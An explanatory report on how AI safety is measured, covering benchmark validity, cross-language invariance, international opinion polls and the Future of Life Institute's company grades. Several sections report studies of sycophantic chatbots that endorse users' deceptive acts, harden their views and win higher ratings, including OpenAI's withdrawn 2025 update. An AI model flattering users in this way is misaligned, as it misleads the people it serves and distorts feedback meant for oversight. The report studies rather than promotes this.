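# Measuring the Safety of AI Systems Across Countries, Users and Settings

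## What does it mean to measure the safety of an AI system?

Measuring the safety of an AI system means giving a number or grade to how well it avoids causing harm. Most current work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer typed requests, and the chatbots and other products that companies build on them. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to decide what to regulate. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of test requests with a rule for scoring the answers. Other methods include user surveys, grades from expert panels, and records of what happens when people use a product.

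A safety test measures only one safety property, under particular conditions. A safety property is a specified way in which a system avoids causing harm, such as refusing to assist a fraud. The conditions matter because the same chatbot can refuse a request in one language and comply in another, or do well in the laboratory and then fail when used in a company's hiring software.

### Model, system, company, country

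People use the word "safe" for at least four things. The first is the model, which is the trained program on its own. The second is the system that people use. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, defines a system as one or more models joined to other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. The third is the company, whose safety is a matter of its policies, staff and disclosures. A panel of experts grades companies for the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The fourth is a country's AI governance, which means its laws, its regulators and whether anyone enforces the rules.

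A safety score for one of these can't be used as a score for another. If a chatbot has a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, a tester who sends such questions straight to the model may record a much higher failure rate than one who types them into the chatbot, and both can be correct. A grade for a whole company is even further removed from any particular product. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations with 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages and recorded the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw an unsafe response. Among xAI's Grok models, the rate ranged from 5.3% to 28.1%, depending on the model and on the settings that control the randomness of its answers. A single grade for xAI could not represent both figures. Similarly, a strict AI law changes a model's answers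 only if a developer alters the model or the product because of it.

The available measures focus heavily on the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical properties of AI from 257 papers and sorted them by the part of the system each one assesses. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its outputs and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (a measure could count under more than one heading). The paper criticises this focus by drawing on safety engineering, which treats safety as arising from how technical, human and organisational parts work together, so harm can occur even when each part does what its designers intended.

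### Deployment context

A system's deployment context is the country, language, user, task and technical setting in which it is used. We can group these conditions into three dimensions.

Country and language go together because a change of country often changes the language, the law and what people find offensive, though not always all three. Users differ in age, expertise, vulnerability and intention. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also helps someone who wants to do harm. The setting covers the task and the product around the model, including its filters, its tools and the workflow it fits into.

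Testers can easily neglect the setting because much of it lies outside the software. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) work through the case of a publicly owned railway that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. The ranking can influence recruiters through its scores and through the order in which they see applications, and recruiters under time pressure may default to the top of the list. A test of the model's outputs would miss this. Holmes and colleagues therefore want evaluators to decide beforehand which questions they can answer from model outputs and which require watching people use the tool.

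Combining the dimensions also produces a large number of contexts. Ten languages, five kinds of user and twenty settings already make a thousand, so every real evaluation tests only a small sample, and claims about the rest have to rely on argument.

### From a construct to a number

A construct is the attribute that a score is supposed to measure. Safety is a construct that nobody can observe directly, so researchers must infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain this difficulty by comparing a person's height, which can be measured with a ruler, with their socioeconomic status, which has to be inferred from things such as income, education and occupation.

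*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, and uses an example to show how a concept becomes a number. Suppose someone wants to know how much of a chatbot's text demeans social groups. They first have to define which groups they mean and what counts as demeaning. Next they choose indicators, the observable signs of demeaning text. Wallach and colleagues suggest linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They then decide which outputs to sample and who will read them. The readers could be sociolinguists, who know the patterns; members of the groups, who know the experience; or crowdworkers, who are cheapest. To score the outputs, the readers count the occurrences of each pattern and add up the counts.

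Each step can lose part of the construct. In this example, the list of patterns leaves out common slurs and the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which some of them find demeaning, so even a perfectly accurate count would miss both. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to jump from a vague idea straight to an instrument, and a large review partly supports this. In *Measuring what Matters* (a different work from Rismani's of the same title), Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested; the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

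The last step, interpreting the result, requires information from outside the test. Yu and colleagues start with two similar refusal rates for the model Claude 3 Haiku, 97.8% for prompts about self-harm and 95.1% for hateful or toxic prompts. They then multiply each failure rate by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, because the two kinds of request are not equally common. This gives roughly 1 unsafe answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate. The estimates are crude because they assume that real users phrase their requests as the test does, and they leave out how bad each unsafe answer would be. Still, they show that a refusal rate alone provides little information about exposure, the amount of use over which harmful events are counted.

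### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If an unchanged chatbot scores 95% on a fraud test on Monday and 80% on Friday, the test is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach mention a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Chatbots are harder to measure reliably because they usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the models' underlying safety accounted for 24% of the variation in results with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten.

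Repeating a measurement reduces only random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, distinguishes random error from systematic error, which pushes every measurement in the same direction. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights reported on dating websites, where men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would not correct these exaggerations.

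Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is meant to measure. A chatbot that refuses every request, even a question about the dose of aspirin, gets full marks on a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests, although it has shown no judgement about harm. One way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same concept agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. A weak correlation does not prove that either test is bad, since two sound tests may define bias differently. Their finding on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups that developers use to test for bias, is harder to excuse. Its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests did than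 like other bias tests did. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained. A chatbot that refuses every harmful request made in a single message may comply after twenty minutes of persuasion. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% rely on isolated single-turn exchanges, so this concern applies to most of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names four things that can vary between a study and the real world: persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. The "treatment" is the AI itself, which developers keep updating. The paper advises reading a single study as information about one configuration.

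Measurement invariance is the condition that equal scores mean the same thing in every group compared. If a fraud prompt becomes vaguer in its Thai translation, a chatbot's better score in Thai may be due to the translation. Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula for the probability of a safe answer:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of the prompt in English is β, the general difficulty of the language is γ, and α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The remaining term, τ, is the extra difficulty a prompt has in a particular language for equally safe models. A prompt is invariant when τ is zero.

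In an invented example where θ is 2, α is 1 and everything else is 0, the model answers safely 88% of the time. If τ rises to 1 for the Thai version, the figure drops to 73%, although the model's safety has not changed. Estimating τ from real data requires some prompts that behave alike in all languages, to serve as fixed points for the scale. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 prompts with a statistical test, a method they describe as a heuristic.

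Such shifts are common, at least in tests of ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the items it tested behaved significantly differently from their English versions. Surveys have the same problem, since people in two countries may understand a question or use the answer scale differently. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, a study of a psychology questionnaire in Poland and the United States, describes how researchers check for this in stages. If the questions relate to the underlying attitude equally strongly in both countries, researchers can compare correlations. To compare averages, or rank countries by them, they must also show that people with the same attitude give the same answers wherever they live.

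### Opinion or observation, combined or separate

Measures of safety differ in the data they use and in how they report it. A perception-based measure uses people's opinions or judgments, while a behavioural measure uses recorded outputs, actions or outcomes of the system. All four combinations exist, since either kind can take the form of a composite index, which is one score calculated from several indicators, or of disaggregated metrics, which give a separate result for each property, group or context.

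| | Opinion | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | AI Safety Index: expert judgments, brought together in an overall grade for each company | HarmBench: one attack success rate across many kinds of harmful request |
| Separate | Self-reported trust: users state how far they trust a system | *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026): acceptability and refusal rates, by type of harm and language |

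Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench for reporting a single rate, which hides differences between kinds of risk. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard that averages several benchmarks, belongs in the same cell as HarmBench. Rismani and colleagues list self-reported trust among existing measures, but a user can trust an unsafe product. The multilingual exercise in the last cell tested two models in ten languages on five types of harm, including privacy and violent crime. The ARIA pilot run by NIST, the US standards agency, does not fit the table because it combines opinions and observed behaviour in one index.

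The distinction between the columns is also not sharp, because labelling a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe takes judgment. In the multilingual exercise, a language model (an LLM judge) labelled the answers and people checked the labels. A second reader can still go back to the recorded answer and dispute its label, whereas a survey's data are the opinions themselves.

The usual debate is between a "perception-based composite" and "disaggregated, actionable" metrics, which are in opposite corners of this table. They differ in both data and reporting, so if their results differ for a product, the cause may be that people misjudge its behaviour, or only that one of them averages the results. Suppose chatbot A fails 2% of the time on nine types of harm and 50% on the tenth, and chatbot B fails 7% of the time on all ten. A has the better average, 6.8% against 7%, purely because of the averaging.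 A fair comparison would change either the data or the reporting and keep the other fixed. "Actionable" adds a further condition, that an identified party can use the metric to decide what to change and to check whether the change worked. Results reported separately can easily fail to meet it.

### Two meanings of "objective"

People who prefer observed behaviour often call it objective. The word can mean that others can repeat the procedure and get the same result, or that the result is a fact independent of anyone's judgment.

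A measurement can be repeatable without capturing what it is meant to measure. COMPAS, for example, is a program that scores how likely defendants in US courts are to reoffend. According to Jacobs and Wallach, its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Anyone with the records can count arrests and get the same number, but that number isn't a count of crimes, because some arrests are false and many crimes lead to no arrest.

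In a safety test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 graded answers against a written scale, and two of the researchers graded 300 of the answers themselves. Agreement between the human and model grades was between 0.80 and 0.83, on a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is decent evidence that the grades do not depend much on who applies the scale. But agreement between graders cannot show whether the scale puts the line between safe and unsafe in the right place.

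Making a measurement repeatable still takes work, but people know how to do it. Yu and colleagues want testers to record the exact model version, the date of access, the random seeds and the version of the judge, since small changes in any of these can change the result. Measurements that don't depend on judgment are rarer. Some facts about a chatbot come close, such as whether a reply contained a certain person's phone number or whether an AI agent deleted a file. But calling either one a harm requires deciding whose interests count and what the user was entitled to ask for. Even measuring height, Jacobs and Wallach remark, involves deciding whether to count shoes, and sitting height may matter more for a person in a wheelchair.

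Repeatability is the easier of the two because people only have to fix their judgments in advance and write them down, not agree on them. Two laboratories that disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock can still run the same test and report the same number.

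## What do surveys of public and user opinion measure?

Pollsters now ask people in dozens of countries what they think of AI. They usually ask about trust, worry or expected benefits, and rarely about narrow safety properties, such as whether a system refuses to help with fraud. The answers reflect how safe a system is only to the extent that people have noticed what it does, and many other things affect the answers too.

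### From a question to a national score

A survey consists of items, which are questions or statements with a fixed set of answers. Morning Consult, a US polling company, asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing, and they answer "a lot", "some", "not much", "not at all" or "don't know". *The AI Trust Report* (2026), by Morning Consult, measures trust in AI mainly as trust in AI brands, individually or averaged. An item like this measures a company's reputation but not the reasons for it, so someone who dislikes the owner's politics could give the same answer as someone whose mother got bad medical advice from the chatbot.

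Academic researchers prefer to measure an attitude with several items, because the quirks of any single wording then partly cancel out. For example, an invented trust index might ask people to rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): AI gives accurate answers, AI keeps personal data private, AI treats people fairly, and AI is dangerous. Agreeing with the last statement indicates distrust, so the researcher reverses its scale and counts a 2 as a 6. Someone who answers 6, 5, 3 and 2 scores (6 + 5 + 3 + 6) / 4 = 5. Averaging assumes that the four answers reflect one underlying attitude. If they don't, the score of 5 hides that this person agrees that AI is accurate but disagrees that it is fair.

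To describe a country, researchers need a sample that resembles its population, and they weight the answers where it doesn't. If graduates make up 60% of the sample but 30% of adults, each graduate's answer counts half and everyone else's counts 1.75 times. But weighting can't add people the survey didn't reach. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), produced with the accounting firm KPMG, is one of the largest studies of this kind. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% of them used AI regularly. In a 2026 Gallup poll of 37 countries, the median share who had *never* used it was 57%. The two studies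 covered different countries and asked about use differently. How the researchers found their respondents probably matters too, since people who are easy to reach online are also more likely to use AI.

### Two polls from September 2026

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published its latest international results on 17 September 2026, and Gallup published its results a few days later. Each survey covered 37 countries, and the two give nearly opposite impressions.

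Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May, and ran separate surveys in the United States, according to its report *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that a median of 37% were more concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In the United States, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

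Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall, but that worry was high in Western countries. According to Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, an average of 72% of people said they felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% said they felt worried, sad or angry. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 countries. Worry was highest in the United States.

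Some of the contrast arises because Gallup polled China and Vietnam, two of the most enthusiastic countries, and Pew did not. But it also appears in Nigeria and Singapore, which both organisations polled. More than two-thirds of respondents there told Gallup that AI would mostly make daily life better, but Pew did not find more excited people than concerned ones in either country.

The form of the question explains much of this. Pew's respondents had to choose one side or the middle, whereas Gallup's could say yes to every feeling that applied. Gallup's two averages add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents, on average, reported both positive and negative feelings. Gallup also counted curiosity as positive, although people can be curious about something they fear.

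Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* why Gallup chose separate questions. Its researchers first interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom and tried asking whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, but participants resisted choosing one. One woman in India called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried, and a British participant was relaxed about their own future but worried about people early in their careers.

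How people feel about AI can also differ from what they expect it to do. In Pew's survey, South Koreans are among the most likely to expect job losses from AI but among the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

Neither poll asked whether a particular chatbot was safe. Gallup came closest when it asked whether people trusted the information AI gives them. Even among daily users, half or fewer said yes in Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Trust tends to be higher in poorer countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports greater trust and acceptance in emerging economies, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Pew, the Melbourne study and the polling company Ipsos, describes Southeast Asian countries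 as consistently the most optimistic. Because several pollsters found this pattern, one odd questionnaire is unlikely to explain it, though all the polls could reflect the same habit in how people answer surveys.

### Why two countries answer differently about the same systems

Greater exposure to AI does not seem to explain why concern is more widespread in high-income countries. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 50% of adults in high-income countries had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 27% in middle-income countries. But within many countries, people who have heard more about AI are more optimistic. In Germany, 26% of those who had heard a lot were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of the rest.

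Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because people in rich countries are better informed but worry more. A median of 40% were mainly concerned, compared with 31% in middle-income countries. This is the opposite of the pattern within countries, so something else must differ between them. Even within one country, worry doesn't fall steadily as use rises. Cave reports that in the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried AI. None of these figures establish whether exposure affects worry or the reverse, because worried people may use AI less.

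Low exposure also changes who answers. Gallup puts its attitude questions only to people who have heard of AI, and in Malawi that was 12% of adults. In a sample of about 1,000, that leaves roughly 120 people, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points before any correction for how Gallup drew the sample. These people are also unlikely to resemble the other 88% of adults.

Observers also point to news and politics to explain public opinion. A start-up adviser whom Cave interviewed thought worry was rising in Singapore as stories about AI agents going rogue spread, and a risk researcher noted that many Asian governments present AI as a tool for economic growth. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, attributes China's high trust in technology companies, around 30 points above the American figure, to tightly controlled information. Nobody in these reports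 tested these interpretations.

The evidence on trust in institutions is better. Pew Research Center asked people in 12 countries how much they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively (*Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). In all 12, people with a favourable view of China were more likely to trust it to do so. In Peru, 57% of those with a favourable view trusted it, against 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Presumably few Peruvians have studied Chinese AI regulation, so many of them were probably giving their general opinion of China.

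Respondents can misunderstand a survey question even when every word is translated correctly. Lau and Nugroho found that some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general, and that an abstract definition of AI confused people in all four countries. Gallup therefore defines AI through common uses, names specific tools, and adapts the examples to each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries may have different products in mind.

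Finally, people have different habits when they use rating scales. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared how high-school students answered 57 seven-point scales. Japanese and Chinese students chose the midpoint more often than North American students, and students in the United States chose the ends of the scale most often.

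### A model of the answer

News and experience can change what people think of AI. Translation and scale habits change the answer while the opinion stays the same. Survey researchers separate the two with a model of how an attitude turns into an answer:

x = intercept + loading × attitude + error

Here x is a person's answer to one item. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero, and the error is the chance variation in the answer on that day.

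Suppose people in two countries trust AI equally, with an average attitude of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey item runs from 1 to 7 and has a loading of 0.6 in both countries. In country A the intercept is 1.0, so the average answer is 1.0 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.0. In country B the translators chose a milder word for "trust", so people agree more readily. The intercept there is 1.5 and the average answer is 4.5.

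Newspapers tend to report percentages, which make the false difference look larger. If answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the pollster counts everyone above 4.5 as trusting AI, 36% of people in A count as trusting AI and 50% in B. This 14-point gap comes entirely from one word, and a bigger sample would only make it look more certain.

Measurement invariance comes in three levels.

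| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which attitude | Only the general structure of opinion |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the attitude goes with other things, such as age or use |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average attitudes, and so rankings of countries |

The example above passes the first two levels and fails the third. If the loading in B were 0.3 instead of 0.6, metric invariance would fail as well. A rise of 2 units in trust would then move the average answer by 1.2 points in A but only 0.6 in B, so the same change in opinion would look half as large in B.

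To test for invariance, which requires several items, researchers fit the model to all countries at once, first with few restrictions, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts, and check at each step whether it fits the data noticeably worse. Suppose the index has four items with equal loadings and only one has the mild translation. People in B then score half a point higher on that item and the same as A on the other three. No difference in attitude could produce this pattern, so the researcher can spot the bad item. But if people in B answer every item half a point higher, out of politeness for instance, the data look exactly as they would if B trusted AI more, so the test passes even though the ranking is wrong.

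Measurement invariance can be tested on scales with several items, but not on Pew's single question about concern and excitement alone. In *Assessing the attitude towards artificial intelligence*, Sindermann and colleagues (2021) gave five statements, including one about trusting AI, to 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the United Kingdom. The statements formed two groups, acceptance and fear, and the grouping was similar in all three samples. This similarity supports configural invariance, which is not enough to conclude that one country trusts AI more than another. The British sample was also small for this kind of analysis.

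### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes can correct for habits in using a rating scale that affect a respondent's answers to every item. A vignette is a short description of an invented case, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Because everyone reads the same description, differences in these ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. Respondents also rated how much say invented people had, such as a man without clean water who cannot vote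 and thinks nobody in government cares. After the researchers used those ratings to adjust the answers, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

Surveys could do the same for chatbots. Respondents would rate the safety of the chatbot they use from 1 to 5, then rate three invented ones: one that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, one that gives the right dose without any warning, and one that gives the right dose and suggests asking a pharmacist. A respondent in country A might give the invented chatbots 1, 2 and 4 and her own a 3, while a respondent in country B gives them 2, 3 and 5 and his own a 4. His raw score is higher, but both respondents place their own chatbot between the second and third examples, so their adjusted scores are equal.

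The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes, and it fails if they are more lenient towards a chatbot they have grown fond of. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the described case in the same way, and it fails if people in one country assume a pharmacist will check every dose and so care little about a missing warning. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva and colleagues, 2011) tested both assumptions on older people in England who rated their own memory and mobility. The data contradicted both, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for memory. Vignettes correct only how people report their beliefs, so someone's adjusted score will still be wrong if she hasn't noticed that her chatbot has been giving wrong doses.

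### Opinions checked against effects

Experiments on flattering chatbots suggest that people notice little of one kind of harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often, including in cases that involved deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either flattering or not.

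Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who compared the two versions by user ratings would have picked the one with the worse effect. Participants reported these convictions and intentions themselves, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Still, the comparison is much stronger evidence than a survey, because participants were assigned to the chatbots at random.

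*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports a similar result for politics from three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. Yet participants saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased. Surveys could easily ask users about bias as a safety property, but these users seem to have judged it by whether the chatbot agreed with them.

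Research on corruption has compared perception with reality more directly. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors established local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, counted the gap between that estimate and the official accounts as missing money, and compared it with what villagers said about corruption in the project.

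Villagers were more likely to suspect corruption where more money was missing, and they could tell corruption in the road project from other corruption in the village. But the link was weak, since 10% more missing money went with an increase of only 0.8% in the probability that a villager suspected any corruption. Villagers were better at noticing inflated prices than inflated quantities, and officials stole mostly by inflating quantities. People in ethnically mixed villages also perceived more corruption, although less money was missing there, so a ranking by perception would have put mixed villages and other villages in the wrong order.

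The reasons villagers misjudged corruption in the road project probably apply to chatbot users too. Users can tell when a chatbot is rude or refuses a reasonable request, but they can't easily tell whether it gives other people instructions for fraud or would reveal their personal data to a clever attacker. And if distrust between neighbours can raise perceived corruption, distrust of companies or governments could also raise perceived AI risk. Still, perceptions shouldn't be dismissed entirely, since Olken found that the villagers' suspicions contained some real information.

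### What opinion is good evidence of

For some questions, what people say is the best evidence. If users report that conversations with a companion chatbot leave them anxious, that is direct evidence of distress, and inspecting the chatbot's outputs would be a poor substitute. Similarly, expert grades can't show whether patients will tolerate an AI system reading their scans. Stanford HAI describes wide gaps between what AI experts and the public expect from AI in employment, the economy and healthcare.

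Surveys can also pick up signs of over-reliance, or trusting a system more than its performance justifies. The New Times reports that in the Melbourne study, only 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% reported mistakes in their work because of AI. Evidently, general distrust doesn't make people check the output. The 56% includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the true share may be higher. To show that people rely on a chatbot too much, researchers also need to know how often it is right, which they can't learn from a questionnaire.

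Users also find problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, and began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, reports that OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. The company had given more weight in training to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. After the release, users complained in public, often with screenshots of the conversations. Unlike a thumbs-up, which records only that someone was pleased, a screenshot lets other people judge what the chatbot wrote.

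## How do expert panels turn evidence into one safety grade?

Members of an expert panel read a file of evidence before giving an opinion, which survey respondents rarely do. One such panel grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The fourth edition (July 2026) covers five American-owned companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and the French company Mistral. The index records the reviewers' opinions, though some of the evidence they read describes observed behaviour.

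### From a file of evidence to a C+

The institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains. Each indicator is a set of facts about each company, not a number. For the bug bounty indicator, for example, staff describe how a company rewards outsiders who report safety faults in its models, or note that it has no public programme. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model documentation, research papers, news reports and published test results. They also sent each company a survey about things it might not have published, such as how it protects whistleblowers.

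Seven reviewers then read the file. Six hold university posts, and the seventh runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers used the institute's written scale to give each company a letter grade, but only in the domains that matched their expertise. In Risk Assessment, a B requires robust testing with limited external review, and a D means fragmented testing with no external review.

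Staff converted the letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus). They averaged the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided how much each one counted. One reviewer could base a grade for Current Harms mainly on test results and another mainly on lawsuits over suicides, and readers could not tell this from the published average.

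| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing | Published score | Average of the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
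| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The last column, which does not come from the institute, shows the overall scores a reader would get by working them out from the six published letters. These scores are too low for every company, and they put Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, reversing the institute's order.

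The likely cause is rounding. The overall grades in the table fit a rule that gives each score the highest letter whose value it reaches. OpenAI's 2.28, for example, is a C because it falls just short of 2.3. If the domain letters follow the same rule, an F can mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Alibaba Cloud's letters equal or beat Z.ai's in every domain, so Z.ai must have been ahead on the unrounded scores.

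Letter grades also make small changes look large. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. Its score fell by 0.03 in the 2026 report, whose table lowers its grade to a C, although the text gives a C+ for the same score. xAI's score fell by 0.52, and its grade dropped from a D to an F.

### Weights and compensation

Most composite indices use some version of one formula:

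index = w₁ × n(x₁) + w₂ × n(x₂) + … + wₖ × n(xₖ)

Each x is a raw value, such as a grade or a number of research papers. The function n normalises it, putting all the values on a common scale. Each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the AI Safety Index, the letter scale normalises the values, and each domain has a weight of one sixth. For counts, a common method is to subtract the lowest value in the group and divide by the range. If countries published between 10 and 110 safety papers, a country with 60 gets (60 − 10) / (110 − 10) = 0.5.

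Weighting the domains equally is still a choice, and it doesn't give every indicator equal weight. Information Sharing has ten indicators and Existential Safety has four. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, each one in Information Sharing would count for 1.7% of the overall score and each one in Existential Safety for 4.2%.

Adding the scores allows a good score to offset a bad one, which is called compensation. Meta is fourth overall with 1.32, well ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But in Current Harms, the domain most closely related to how the systems behave, Meta has a D- and the two Chinese companies have a C-. Meta makes up the difference in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance and Information Sharing, where companies earn credit mostly for their testing, policies and disclosures. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils might not accept higher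 scores in those domains as compensation for a lower one in Current Harms.

If a reader gives Current Harms more weight and divides the rest equally among the other five domains, Z.ai overtakes Meta once Current Harms reaches somewhere between 38% and 49% of the total. The exact figure depends on the decimals hidden by rounding. Meta therefore keeps fourth place under a moderate change of weights, but loses it if Current Harms makes up most of the index.

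The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is much more fragile, since only 0.01 separates them. Alibaba Cloud did better in Governance and Accountability, with a D- against Z.ai's F. If Alibaba Cloud's unrounded governance score were 0.8 and Z.ai's were 0.4, Z.ai would average 0.98 in the other five domains and Alibaba Cloud 0.88. Raising the weight of governance from 16.7% to 19% would then reverse their order. A smaller gap in governance would require a larger increase, but a large enough one would always reverse the order. Their ranks are therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two companies.

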